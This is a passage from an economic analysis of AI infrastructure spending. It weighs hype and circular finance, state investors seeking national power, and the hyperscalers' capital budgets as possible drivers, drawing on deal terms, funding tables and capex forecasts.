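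Who guarantees to buy from whom also helps distinguish hype from a race. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity fits hype better, because it protects one of Nvidia's own customers from weak demand and may lead CoreWeave to buy more chips than it could otherwise justify. Anthropic's promise to buy a minimum amount from Google fits a race better, since it secures Google a customer that might have gone elsewhere.

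Cancellation rights show how seriously to take a deal's announced value. A supplier building for a customer it wants to keep will usually try to make the contract hard to leave, as Amazon and Google did. If both sides mainly want an impressive announcement, they can name a very large sum and keep the right to cancel. Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent fits that description. SpaceX's contracts may too, but Anthropic has a practical reason to want short-term capacity while it waits for its cheaper long-term machines.

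Judging by these features, most of Anthropic's deals look more like suppliers competing for a valuable customer than suppliers creating artificial demand. OpenAI's deals are harder to classify. AMD's warrants look like a bid for OpenAI's business, but Nvidia's guarantee could be meant either to keep OpenAI from switching to AMD or to sustain an unaffordable project.

### What the hype view predicts

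If hype and circular finance are driving most of the spending, the following should happen, though other explanations predict some of it too.

- Suppliers' support should grow faster than the labs' revenue from outside customers. Nvidia's share purchases fit this, but Anthropic's own growth doesn't.
- Announced sums should shrink when companies have to sign contracts. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI fell from $100 billion to $30 billion, and its guarantee was less than half of the reported $250 billion. Anthropic's minimum with Google went the other way, rising from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two versions of its filing.
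- Investors should reward announcements of circular deals. Nvidia's shares rose 4 percent when it announced the OpenAI plan in September 2025 but fell 4.5 percent on the report of the guarantee in July 2026. Investors therefore seem to have become more skeptical.
- Spending should fall when investors become nervous, even if customers keep ordering. St. Amant and colleagues think investors' willingness to take risks may already be near its limit.
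- As new data centers open, rental prices should fall, ready machines should stand idle, and suppliers should have to pay under their guarantees.
- Trouble at one lab should quickly spread to its suppliers, their lenders and other labs. Tech stocks fell on December 4, 2026 after disclosures about Nvidia and OpenAI, Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, reported. One bad day is weak evidence, since the same news could also have changed investors' views of real demand.

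## The case that investors and governments are paying for national power

Governments control some of the frontier labs' largest investors. A government might accept a lower return than a private investor would if it also got data centers at home, a supply of advanced chips or early access to the best models. People who see AI as a contest between states argue that part of the money pays for these things. They add that governments steer far more spending than they provide themselves.

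### The state funds behind the labs

MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, has the widest holdings. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) dates the idea for the company to 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. According to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, and its backers are the state investor Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs MGX and is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so he is responsible for both the fund's returns and the country's security.

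The table shows the role of the main state funds in recent funding rounds. It combines Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) with reports from Zawya, TechNode Global and Fortune (2026).

| Fund | Lab and date | Whole round ($ billions) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI, March 2026 | 122 | Co-lead |
| MGX | Anthropic, February 2026 | 30 | Co-lead |
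| MGX | Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | Investor |
| MGX | xAI, January 2026 | 20 | Investor |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, early 2026 | 20 | Invested $3 billion |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Anthropic, September 2025 | 13 | Investor |
| QIA | Anthropic, February 2026 | 30 | Investor |
| QIA | Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | Investor |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic, February 2026 | 30 | Lead |
| GIC | Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | Co-lead |
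| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | Investor |

HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, supplied 15 percent of the round it joined. The other funds have mostly not disclosed how much they invested, but the list of investors in Anthropic's May round allows a rough estimate. Investors had promised $15 billion of the $65 billion earlier (GIC, 2026), which leaves $50 billion. If the 29 publicly named investors, including the four state funds, had split that equally, each would have paid about $1.7 billion. Even if each state fund had paid double that, the four together would have supplied only about a fifth of the full $65 billion.

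The shares give the state funds little formal power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust elects most of the directors, so the state funds could not take control of the board even if they all voted together. Large private investors often negotiate access to financial information, but that access does not give them a say in who may use a model.

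MGX also has to answer to outside investors. It raised nearly $50 billion from them for a new AI fund in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). Some of these investors are pension funds, which presumably expect a return and have no interest in Emirati influence.

State-owned investors spent $66 billion on AI and digitalization in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. That is 9 percent of what the four main hyperscalers plan to spend on capex in 2026. A study by IE University in Madrid, reported in DealStreetAsia's *Geopolitical shifts drive sovereign funds towards national priorities, study finds*, implies a higher figure. It counted $404 billion of direct investments by sovereign funds in the 18 months to December 2025, about a third of them related to AI. The study's author called that total "the tip of the iceberg"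 because funds don't disclose many deals. By either estimate, state funds matter much more to the labs, which depend on outside investors, than to Amazon or Microsoft.

### From Abu Dhabi's money to Nvidia's chips

American companies need a license from the US Commerce Department to send the best chips to the UAE, so the country's investments and its chip supply have been part of the same negotiations.

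MGX bought OpenAI shares in October 2024. In January 2025 it became one of the first equity investors in Stargate, OpenAI's program to build data centers in the United States, and in March the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years. In May the American and UAE governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 would build the first gigawatt, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI also said it would make ChatGPT available across the UAE. The UAE agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home.

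The chips came more slowly. A preliminary agreement in May 2025 reportedly allowed the UAE to buy 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. In November the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of its yearly share under that agreement. Buying 35,000 GB300s would cost $1.4 billion at an assumed $40,000 each. Running them would take very roughly 80 megawatts, less than half of the first phase's power capacity.

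Companies seldom publish how many chips they deliver, but Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had already put the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in the UAE. It also had a license to send the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 in 2024, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. So Abu Dhabi could get some chips without buying shares in American labs, as long as an American company controlled the chips.

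The larger permissions came after the UAE promised to invest, which supports the national-power view. But Washington granted them, and nobody outside the talks can say how much MGX's stakes in labs contributed, compared with the much larger promise to invest in the United States or the break with Chinese suppliers.

Saudi Arabia's deal with xAI links investment in a lab to local computing capacity more directly. In November 2025, xAI and HUMAIN announced a 500-megawatt data center in the kingdom, and HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI about three months later. HUMAIN has therefore funded a customer for its own data centers, which resembles a circular deal with a state-backed company as the supplier. Fortune reported that HUMAIN's xAI holding became SpaceX shares when xAI merged with SpaceX, so HUMAIN may also be able to sell its stake for a profit.

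Singapore's investments don't seem to have come with a comparable arrangement. In its February announcement, GIC (2026) wrote about the number of large customers and how they expand their use of Claude, as one would expect of an ordinary growth investor.

### What the US government contributes

The federal government's best-known investment in this industry is its stake in the chip maker Intel. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. Little of this was new money, since $5.7 billion came from grants it had awarded but not yet paid and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

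One term of the deal points to a national purpose. The government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning a majority of its chip-manufacturing business. An investor who wanted only a profit would want the right to buy whenever the shares rose. This condition discourages Intel from selling the factories, because a sale could let the government buy shares cheaply at the other shareholders' expense. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and the government's stake may have made that easier.

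The Defense Department's contracts with labs are much smaller. In mid-2025 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million equals less than ten hours of the hyperscalers' planned 2026 capital spending.

Tax law involves more money. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from taxable income in the year they start using it. For the $60 million batch of servers in the earlier example, the ordinary five-year tax schedule would let the company deduct 20 percent in the first year and save $2.5 million at the 21 percent federal rate. Under the new law, it can deduct the full price that year and save $12.6 million. The extra $10.1 million is mostly a delay in paying tax, because the company has no deductions left for the servers in later years. At a 10 percent discount rate, the delay is worth about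 $1.9 million, or 3 percent of the servers' price.

The write-off would cut the hyperscalers' taxes by about $80 billion in the first year, with a lasting benefit of about $15 billion, if 65 percent of their planned capex goes to servers, all the servers are in the United States and the companies have enough profit to use the deductions. Both figures are upper estimates, since some servers are abroad. The write-off is also weak evidence of a national AI strategy, because it also applies to other equipment, such as tractors.

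| Federal measure | Amount ($ billions) | Share of hyperscalers' planned 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | 8.9 | 1.2% |
| Contracts with four labs | up to 0.8 | 0.1% |
| Faster write-offs, tax delayed in the first year | up to about 80 | 11% |
| Faster write-offs, lasting benefit | up to about 15 | 2% |

Providing land and faster permits costs the government little but can save companies time. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private data centers and power plants, and an executive order told agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. If a $10 billion data center would earn $2 billion a year before depreciation, opening six months earlier brings in $1 billion sooner. That may be worth more to the owner than many subsidies. The order also favors data centers specifically, so it is better evidence of a national aim than the tax write-off.

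The government has been less willing to guarantee the labs' debts. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance data centers. Taxpayers would then cover lenders' losses if a borrower failed, so the borrower could pay less interest. On $100 billion of debt, a rate one percentage point lower saves $1 billion a year. Friar withdrew the remark within hours and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout.

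Days earlier, however, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. On $100 billion of eligible spending, the credit would be worth $35 billion, about four times the Intel stake. OpenAI plainly wanted some form of public money, and it still needs funding. By July 2026 it had more than $665 billion in chip and data center commitments, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The guarantee it got in August 2026 came from Nvidia, not the government. If the government had thought OpenAI's expansion essential to national power, it would have had good reason to offer a guarantee first.

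### Anthropic against the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, is close to an experiment on how much a frontier lab needs its government. Anthropic was the first frontier lab that the department allowed on its classified networks, but it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk". According to experts quoted in OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026), that label typically applies to contractors from hostile countries.

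Anthropic sued in March, and Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation* summarizes the damage its executives predicted in court filings. They had expected more than $500 million of annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026 and thought $150 million tied to the department would disappear at once. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the total effect could reach "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue and feared that raising money would become more expensive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a still larger estimate from insiders, tens of billions of dollars in lost contracts over the coming years. Executives asking a court for quick relief have a reason to stress the harm, so these figures are probably toward the high end of what they believed.

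Even so, Anthropic's annualized revenue kept growing after February. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Sues Pentagon Over Supply-Chain Risk Blacklist* reported that it passed $19 billion in early March, and it passed $47 billion in May. At October's rate of $81 billion, the company takes in more than $200 million a day, which is the most its defense contract could pay in total, and the $500 million expected from the public sector would be 0.6 percent of revenue.

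Investors also kept funding Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in May while the dispute was still in court. The state funds of Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore all took part. Those governments have strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, and the UAE needed US chip licenses. Their funds' decision to invest in a company that the US government had just blacklisted suggests that they weren't investing mainly to please Washington.

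Anthropic might have earned a few billion dollars more without the dispute, but it grew so fast that a loss of that size could go unnoticed, and nobody can check. The executives described specific losses in court filings. For example, a financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract, and a partner switched to a rival's model, ending an expected $100 million of business. Anthropic was short of compute for part of the year, so it may have sold other customers some of the capacity that government work would have used.

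The outcome also depended on how widely the government applied its order. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. But the government had told military contractors to stop doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's main cloud suppliers and resellers, are all military contractors. If the government had made them choose between Anthropic and their military contracts, then without any government spending, Anthropic could have lost far more than its public-sector revenue.

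The courts have so far disagreed about the government's powers. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported in August that a California judge had found the designation to be unlawful retaliation. Under that ruling, the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not punish Anthropic's unrelated business with military contractors, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different rule, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged on November 20 that the court probably would.

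A less famous episode shows more clearly how much a government can hurt a lab's business. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models. A lasting ban on selling its best models would have threatened most of Anthropic's revenue, whereas losing the government as a customer barely slowed its growth.

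The dispute also helped competitors. Pentagon officials said that xAI and OpenAI had gained clearance for classified systems after the dispute began. So a government can influence which lab wins a market even if its purchases are too small to affect the industry's total spending.

### Do the funds want power or profit?

The simplest objection is that the investments have made enough money to please a fund with no interest in national power. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) put MGX's gain on Anthropic at $20 billion after the company's November stock market debut.

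MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and invested in xAI, while QIA has backed both Anthropic and xAI. These holdings are evidence against a state picking a winner, because an investor that wanted one country's champion to win would be unlikely to fund its competitors. But it is hard to tell from them whether the state wants access or profit. A state that wanted access to the best models, whoever made them, would invest in several rivals, and so would a cautious fund manager.

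State funds make many investments with no obvious link to national power. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund was the largest sovereign investor of 2025 at $36.2 billion, and EnterpriseAM's *PIF takes the sovereign investor crown* attributes 80 percent of that to the purchase of a video-game company, Electronic Arts. The fund's other investments came to about $7 billion, less than four days of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending. More than half of the $404 billion in the IE University study went to the United States, which would be surprising if the aim were to build capacity at home.

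Some people who study these funds see a national purpose anyway. Euronext quotes the IE University study's author as saying that governments increasingly use them "to deploy national strategies". A partner at the consultancy Deloitte told the CFA Institute that the funds deliberately align their private investments with long-term national priorities. She mentioned long-term value creation in the same sentence, and most fund managers would probably say they want both.

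A better reply to the objections is that counting only a government's own money misses most of its influence. In a hypothetical $100 billion data center project in Abu Dhabi, a state fund invests $10 billion, private shareholders $20 billion and lenders $70 billion. The state also supplies land, power and a chip license. If nobody would have built the project without that help, the state caused all $100 billion of spending while investing $10 billion. If the companies would otherwise have built the same thing in Texas, the state changed the location but not the total. If they would have built it in Abu Dhabi anyway, the state was only another shareholder and changed neither.

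The Gulf deals look most like the middle case. OpenAI and Microsoft had strong reasons to add compute somewhere, so the Emirati campus probably shifts some capacity from other sites and may let some be built sooner because power is available there. The effect of American permits and tax breaks is harder to judge. They probably make domestic building faster and somewhat cheaper, but companies still need a reason to build, either from customers or from rivals.

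If a government can direct spending without paying for it, as this reply claims, then large public budgets would support the view that investors and governments are paying for national power, but small ones couldn't count against it. Supporting the view therefore requires evidence from contracts and decisions that companies or funds would have made differently without the state.

### What the national-power view predicts

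These predictions concern the terms of deals, since the size of a state's contribution is such a poor guide.

- State funds should accept a lower expected return in exchange for local data centers, licenses or access to models. HUMAIN's investment in xAI may be a case, but GIC's investments in Anthropic don't appear to be.
- Chip licenses should follow investment promises, and a country that breaks its promises should lose licenses. The UAE's experience fits the first half.
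- Funds should avoid a lab that has fallen out with a government they depend on. Three countries' funds did the opposite with Anthropic in May 2026.
- A government should rescue or guarantee a lab that private lenders will no longer fund. The US government ruled out a bailout in 2025, though it was under no great pressure then.
- State funds should keep investing when expected profits fall. Rising share prices have so far rewarded both motives, so a long fall would be a much better test.
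- Labs should keep capacity in a partner country even when it costs more than capacity elsewhere. Cheap energy in the Gulf makes this hard to test there.
- Governments should set terms on who may use the models and chips, and should give up some sales to enforce them. American export controls fit this well, including the brief restrictions on Anthropic's models.

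## Whether the cloud companies spend in response to one another

If the cloud companies are racing, each one's spending should depend partly on what the others spend. Outsiders can check this to some extent, because Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta report their capital spending every quarter and tell investors roughly what they expect to spend over the year.

### What the four companies spent

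By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The table compares each company's capex with the growth of its cloud business. Microsoft's capex growth is estimated from Fitzgerald's total and the other three companies' figures.

| | Capex ($ billions) | Capex growth in a year | Cloud revenue growth in a year | Capex as a share of all revenue |
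|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | 39% | 39% |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 114% | 103% | 40% |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 30% | 48% | 49% |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | – | 54% |

Amazon's spending grew fastest although its cloud business grew slowest. Its share of the three cloud businesses' combined revenue fell from about 47 to 42 percent in a year. A company losing ground to its rivals might well double its budget. But AWS may also have grown more slowly because it was short of machines, in which case Amazon would need to build more even if it ignored its rivals.

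The spending figures match the companies' own accounts, though the companies don't all count the same things. Alphabet's figure is what it paid for property and equipment. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports that Meta's includes principal payments on finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Fitzgerald's figure of $78.7 billion for Amazon's quarter also includes finance leases, so it isn't directly comparable with Amazon's own forecast of about $220 billion in cash capex for 2026. That forecast also covers robots and satellites, D'Innocenzio reports. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the quarter's spending, or about 65 percent.

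More than half of the fall in the four companies' combined 12-month free cash flow, from $209 billion to $62 billion, came in the latest quarter. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion and Alphabet's was $19.7 billion, which leaves about $85 billion for Microsoft and Meta together. Amazon's free cash flow fell because of construction, not a weakening business. Its operating cash flow rose by about $38 billion over the year, while its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, according to figures in Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

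Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments, which include video rights as well as chips and servers. It also has $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that haven't started yet, and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). A company with contracts this large can't cut back quickly when a rival does. If all four companies keep spending next year, that may be mostly because of contracts they signed in earlier years.

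### Who raised their budgets first

For the years before 2026, actual spending is a better guide than forecasts, partly because Microsoft doesn't give an annual capex forecast in its filings. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives the following figures from company accounts, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's fiscal years end in June and Oracle's in May.

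| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 |

In 2023 Amazon and Meta cut their spending, Alphabet's barely changed and Microsoft's rose by about a sixth. Microsoft's lead was longer than the table suggests, because its 2023 figure covers the 12 months to June. In 2024 Alphabet raised its spending by 66 percent, Amazon by 57 percent and Meta by 39 percent. They may have been following Microsoft, or ChatGPT's success in late 2022 could have convinced all four companies separately, with Microsoft building sooner because it was OpenAI's cloud supplier. Oracle's big increase came later and looks more like a response to a customer's order. After signing its $300 billion contract with OpenAI, it forecast spending of $65 billion for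 2026, three times what it spent in 2025.

In October 2025, Alphabet raised its capital spending forecast for the year from $85 billion to $91–93 billion, according to Moomoo, and warned of a significant increase in 2026. The next table shows how the forecasts for 2026 changed, in billions of dollars.

| | January–February 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
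| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | about 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Alphabet gave its first forecast on February 4, in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Amazon announced its $200 billion the same month, $50 billion more than analysts had expected, according to Longterm Wiki. Amazon can hardly have drawn up a budget of that size in a few days, so the timing is weak evidence that it copied Alphabet.

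It is hard to tell which company moved first after that. In June, Wachter and Wachter already put Microsoft at $175 billion but still listed Amazon at $200 billion and Alphabet at $180 billion. By the end of July, Amazon and Alphabet had each added $20 billion. Microsoft may therefore have led again, but analysts compiled its June figure from its quarterly disclosures and remarks to investors, which is weaker evidence than an announced budget.

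Between the start of the year and October, the midpoint of the spending forecast rose by 10 percent for Amazon, 11 percent for Alphabet and 12 percent for Meta. Such similar increases could come from the companies matching one another's spending or from a change in hardware prices. If servers make up 65 percent of each company's budget and their price rises by 17 percent, each budget rises by about 11 percent even if no company buys more servers.

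None of the companies has given a precise spending figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for the five companies including Oracle, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four companies other than Oracle.

### How to estimate a response

Economists would normally approach this question with a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors on one outcome. In its simplest form, it would be

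ln(capex of company i in quarter t) = aᵢ + b · ln(rivals' capex in earlier quarters) + c · ln(company i's own demand) + error.

The logarithms turn changes into percentages, and aᵢ allows each company its own usual level of spending. The coefficient b measures how much a company's spending responds to its rivals' earlier spending, given the same demand from its own customers. If b were 0.4, a company would spend 4 percent more after its rivals had spent 10 percent more. For Amazon, that would add about $9 billion to its 2026 budget. If b were zero, rivals' earlier spending would make no difference.

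The researcher has to choose how long a lag to allow between a rival's spending and a company's response. Sequoia Capital estimates that a new data center for training the largest models takes 18 to 24 months to build. If Amazon decided to build one in early 2024 in response to Microsoft, its spending on buildings might therefore not rise until late 2025. Companies that already have space for more servers can order them sooner. Some responses also come before the rival has spent anything, because companies react to announcements and rumors.

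### Why the estimate would mislead

Suppose four companies of equal size all expect demand for AI to grow by 20 percent a quarter, and each raises its capex at that rate without regard to the others. Each company's capex will be 1.2 times its average rival's capex in the quarter before. A regression that leaves out demand would give b a value of 1, which looks like perfect matching, although the true response is zero. Including demand fixes this only if the researcher can measure what each company expected, and published accounts mostly record what has already happened.

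In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet's capex rose 83 percent while its cloud revenue rose 34 percent, so it seemed to be building far ahead of demand. Cloud revenue growth then reached 82 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and 103 percent in the third. Alphabet's backlog of signed orders grew from $155 billion to $567.7 billion in a year. A regression that measured demand by 2025 revenue would have attributed much of Alphabet's spending to something else, possibly its rivals.

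Another reason revenue is a poor measure of demand is that a company short of machines can only sell what it has installed, so its cloud revenue depends on its past capex. Signed orders are a better measure, but some come from AI labs that may themselves be racing.

A shortage of chips can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If Nvidia can make only a fixed number of chips and Meta buys more of them, Amazon has to buy fewer. The regression would then show Amazon spending less when Meta spends more, even if both are racing as hard as they can. Tax changes and easier credit affect all the companies at once and would make them appear to follow each other.

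Researchers usually handle influences that affect every company by removing what the companies have in common in each quarter and studying the differences that remain. That works poorly here because the companies have nearly the same rivals, so rivals' spending varies little from one company to the next. In 2025 the four main hyperscalers' own spending grew by 48 to 85 percent, but the combined spending of each one's three rivals grew by 60 to 69 percent. The little variation that remains is also misleading, because rivals' spending is the group's total minus the company's own. Removing the total leaves only the company's own earlier spending, with a minus sign.

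The researcher could give more weight to closer rivals, for example by treating Microsoft as more important to Amazon than Meta is. That would help if the weights were right. But there have been only 15 quarters since the start of 2023, which gives 60 observations for the four companies. Because the companies all react to the same news, these provide much less information than 60 independent observations would.

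Even a perfect estimate of b wouldn't measure the whole effect of rivalry. In the earlier example of four companies competing for a $2 trillion prize, b would be negative even though rivalry causes nearly all the spending. So a clearly positive b would be good evidence of a race, but a zero or negative b would not rule one out.

### What researchers have done instead

No published study appears to have estimated how much the cloud companies spend in response to one another. The closest is *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The paper models companies competing for a few dominant positions, using figures from company accounts and disclosed deals. It finds that they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, and about three times as much if demand is less sensitive to price.

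If the 1.5 figure applied to the roughly $730 billion that the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, about $243 billion of it would be excessive. But the model assumes a race and calculates how much waste it causes, so the result isn't evidence that the companies are racing. The model also compares spending with what would be best for society, while the definition of a commercial race uses what a company would spend if its rivals cut back. The first amount may be higher or lower than the second.

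BIS economists made a related argument in the bank's annual report, according to Fortune (2026). They found that as competition pushes capital spending higher, the companies' total payoff after costs shrinks and could become negative.

Wachter and Wachter explain the same spending without rivalry. In their model, a jump in AI productivity makes companies want more equipment, roughly in proportion to the jump. All of them then have far too little and start building at once. To justify the spending expected in 2027, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter infer the size of the jump from the investment, so they too assume their explanation. Two very different models can fit the same rise in capex, which suggests that total spending alone can't show whether the companies are responding to one another.

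### Meta and Apple

Meta's data centers have mostly served its own products. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that people sometimes call it a "quasi-hyperscaler" for this reason. Yet Meta's spending rose by 85 percent in 2025, faster than at any of the other three companies, and its forecast for 2026 is about double the 2025 figure. This suggests that orders from cloud customers don't explain the boom.

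Meta does have some demand of its own. Its revenue grew 26 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and better AI can make its advertising more effective. But its capex grew three times as fast as its revenue and is now a larger share of revenue than at any of the others. Meta has also said it expects AI investments to take longer to pay off than its established business. It is also adding capacity that its capex may not fully show. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029.

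So Meta is spending ahead of customer demand. It may fear that rivals will take over the market for AI assistants, or it may expect its own agent, Muse, to be very profitable whatever rivals do. Meta's record is strong evidence that cloud orders don't explain all the spending, but only moderate evidence for a race.

Apple didn't join in the spending, though it could afford to and had access to the same chip suppliers, tax law and excited investors. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how deeply about 500 large American companies had embedded AI, based on their annual reports. Apple was the only one of the "Magnificent Seven" technology giants that didn't get the top score in every year since 2023. The study also found that the surge in capex among technology companies was limited to fewer than half a dozen.

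Apple's choice suggests that hype and cheap money don't automatically lead every company that could afford to build to do so. It helps less in deciding whether the cloud companies are racing each other or meeting demand. Wang and Chen describe cloud companies' capex as "partly defensive", because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and its partnerships with AI labs. Apple has no comparable cloud business to defend, so it had less reason to race and fewer orders to fill. And since a weaker competitor often does best to spend little, Apple might have stayed out because others were racing.

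Neither Meta nor Apple has a large cloud business, so cloud computing can't explain the contrast between them. Meta decided to build frontier models itself, and nobody outside the company can say how much its rivals' spending influenced that decision.

### Microsoft's smaller budget

Microsoft has come closest to diverging from the other large cloud companies. In July 2026 it left its capital spending forecast for the year unchanged while the others were raising theirs, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). In October it cut the forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion.

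Microsoft's October cut seems to have resulted from late deliveries, as the company said. By Bishop's figures, its capex for the quarter was about $5 billion below its forecast, and it lowered its forecast for the year by the same amount. If it had become more cautious, it would probably have also reduced its plans for the following quarter, but it still expected to spend more than $50 billion that quarter. Some of its contracts for computing capacity had slipped into the first half of 2027, when it expects spending to grow faster. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Hood also said demand still exceeded supply.

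EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) adds that IREN, a specialist company that rents out AI computing capacity, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027. This fits the explanation of late deliveries. Bloomberg and CNBC report that Microsoft is also reviewing its relationships with such companies, which could lead to cancellations. A cancellation would be more informative than a delay. If a rival immediately took over a data center that Microsoft gave up, that would suggest a problem with Microsoft's own plans or customers, whereas if nobody wanted it, demand would look weak everywhere.

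Microsoft's decision not to raise its forecast in July is harder to explain. If it matched its rivals automatically, it would have raised the forecast, since Alphabet had reported a week earlier. Its own orders also gave it reason to, because Azure was growing quickly and customers were waiting. It could probably have afforded the increase, as the only one of the four whose free cash flow was still positive in the third quarter. Perhaps it couldn't get more machines in time, or had already made its increase earlier in the year, if the analysts' June figure was right. Microsoft does not seem to have responded to its rivals' July forecasts within the same round of earnings calls.

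Microsoft's figures also show a problem with using capex to measure how companies respond to one another. Wachter and Wachter note that when hyperscalers rent from companies such as CoreWeave under service contracts, they record the payments as operating costs, not capex. Yet late deliveries from outside suppliers reduced Microsoft's capex, so Microsoft must be recording at least some rented capacity as leases, which count toward capex. A company could therefore appear to cut its spending, or to catch up with a rival, just by changing the type of contract it signs.

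### What data would identify the response

The four companies raised their budgets at about the same time, but the public record can't show that they did so because of each other. Meta's spending makes it unlikely that cloud orders are the full explanation. Microsoft's restraint in July makes automatic matching unlikely, at least over a few months. The record is consistent with a slower, partial response, in which companies take account of their rivals when they plan two or three years ahead. It is also consistent with no response at all, if all four have similar expectations about AI.

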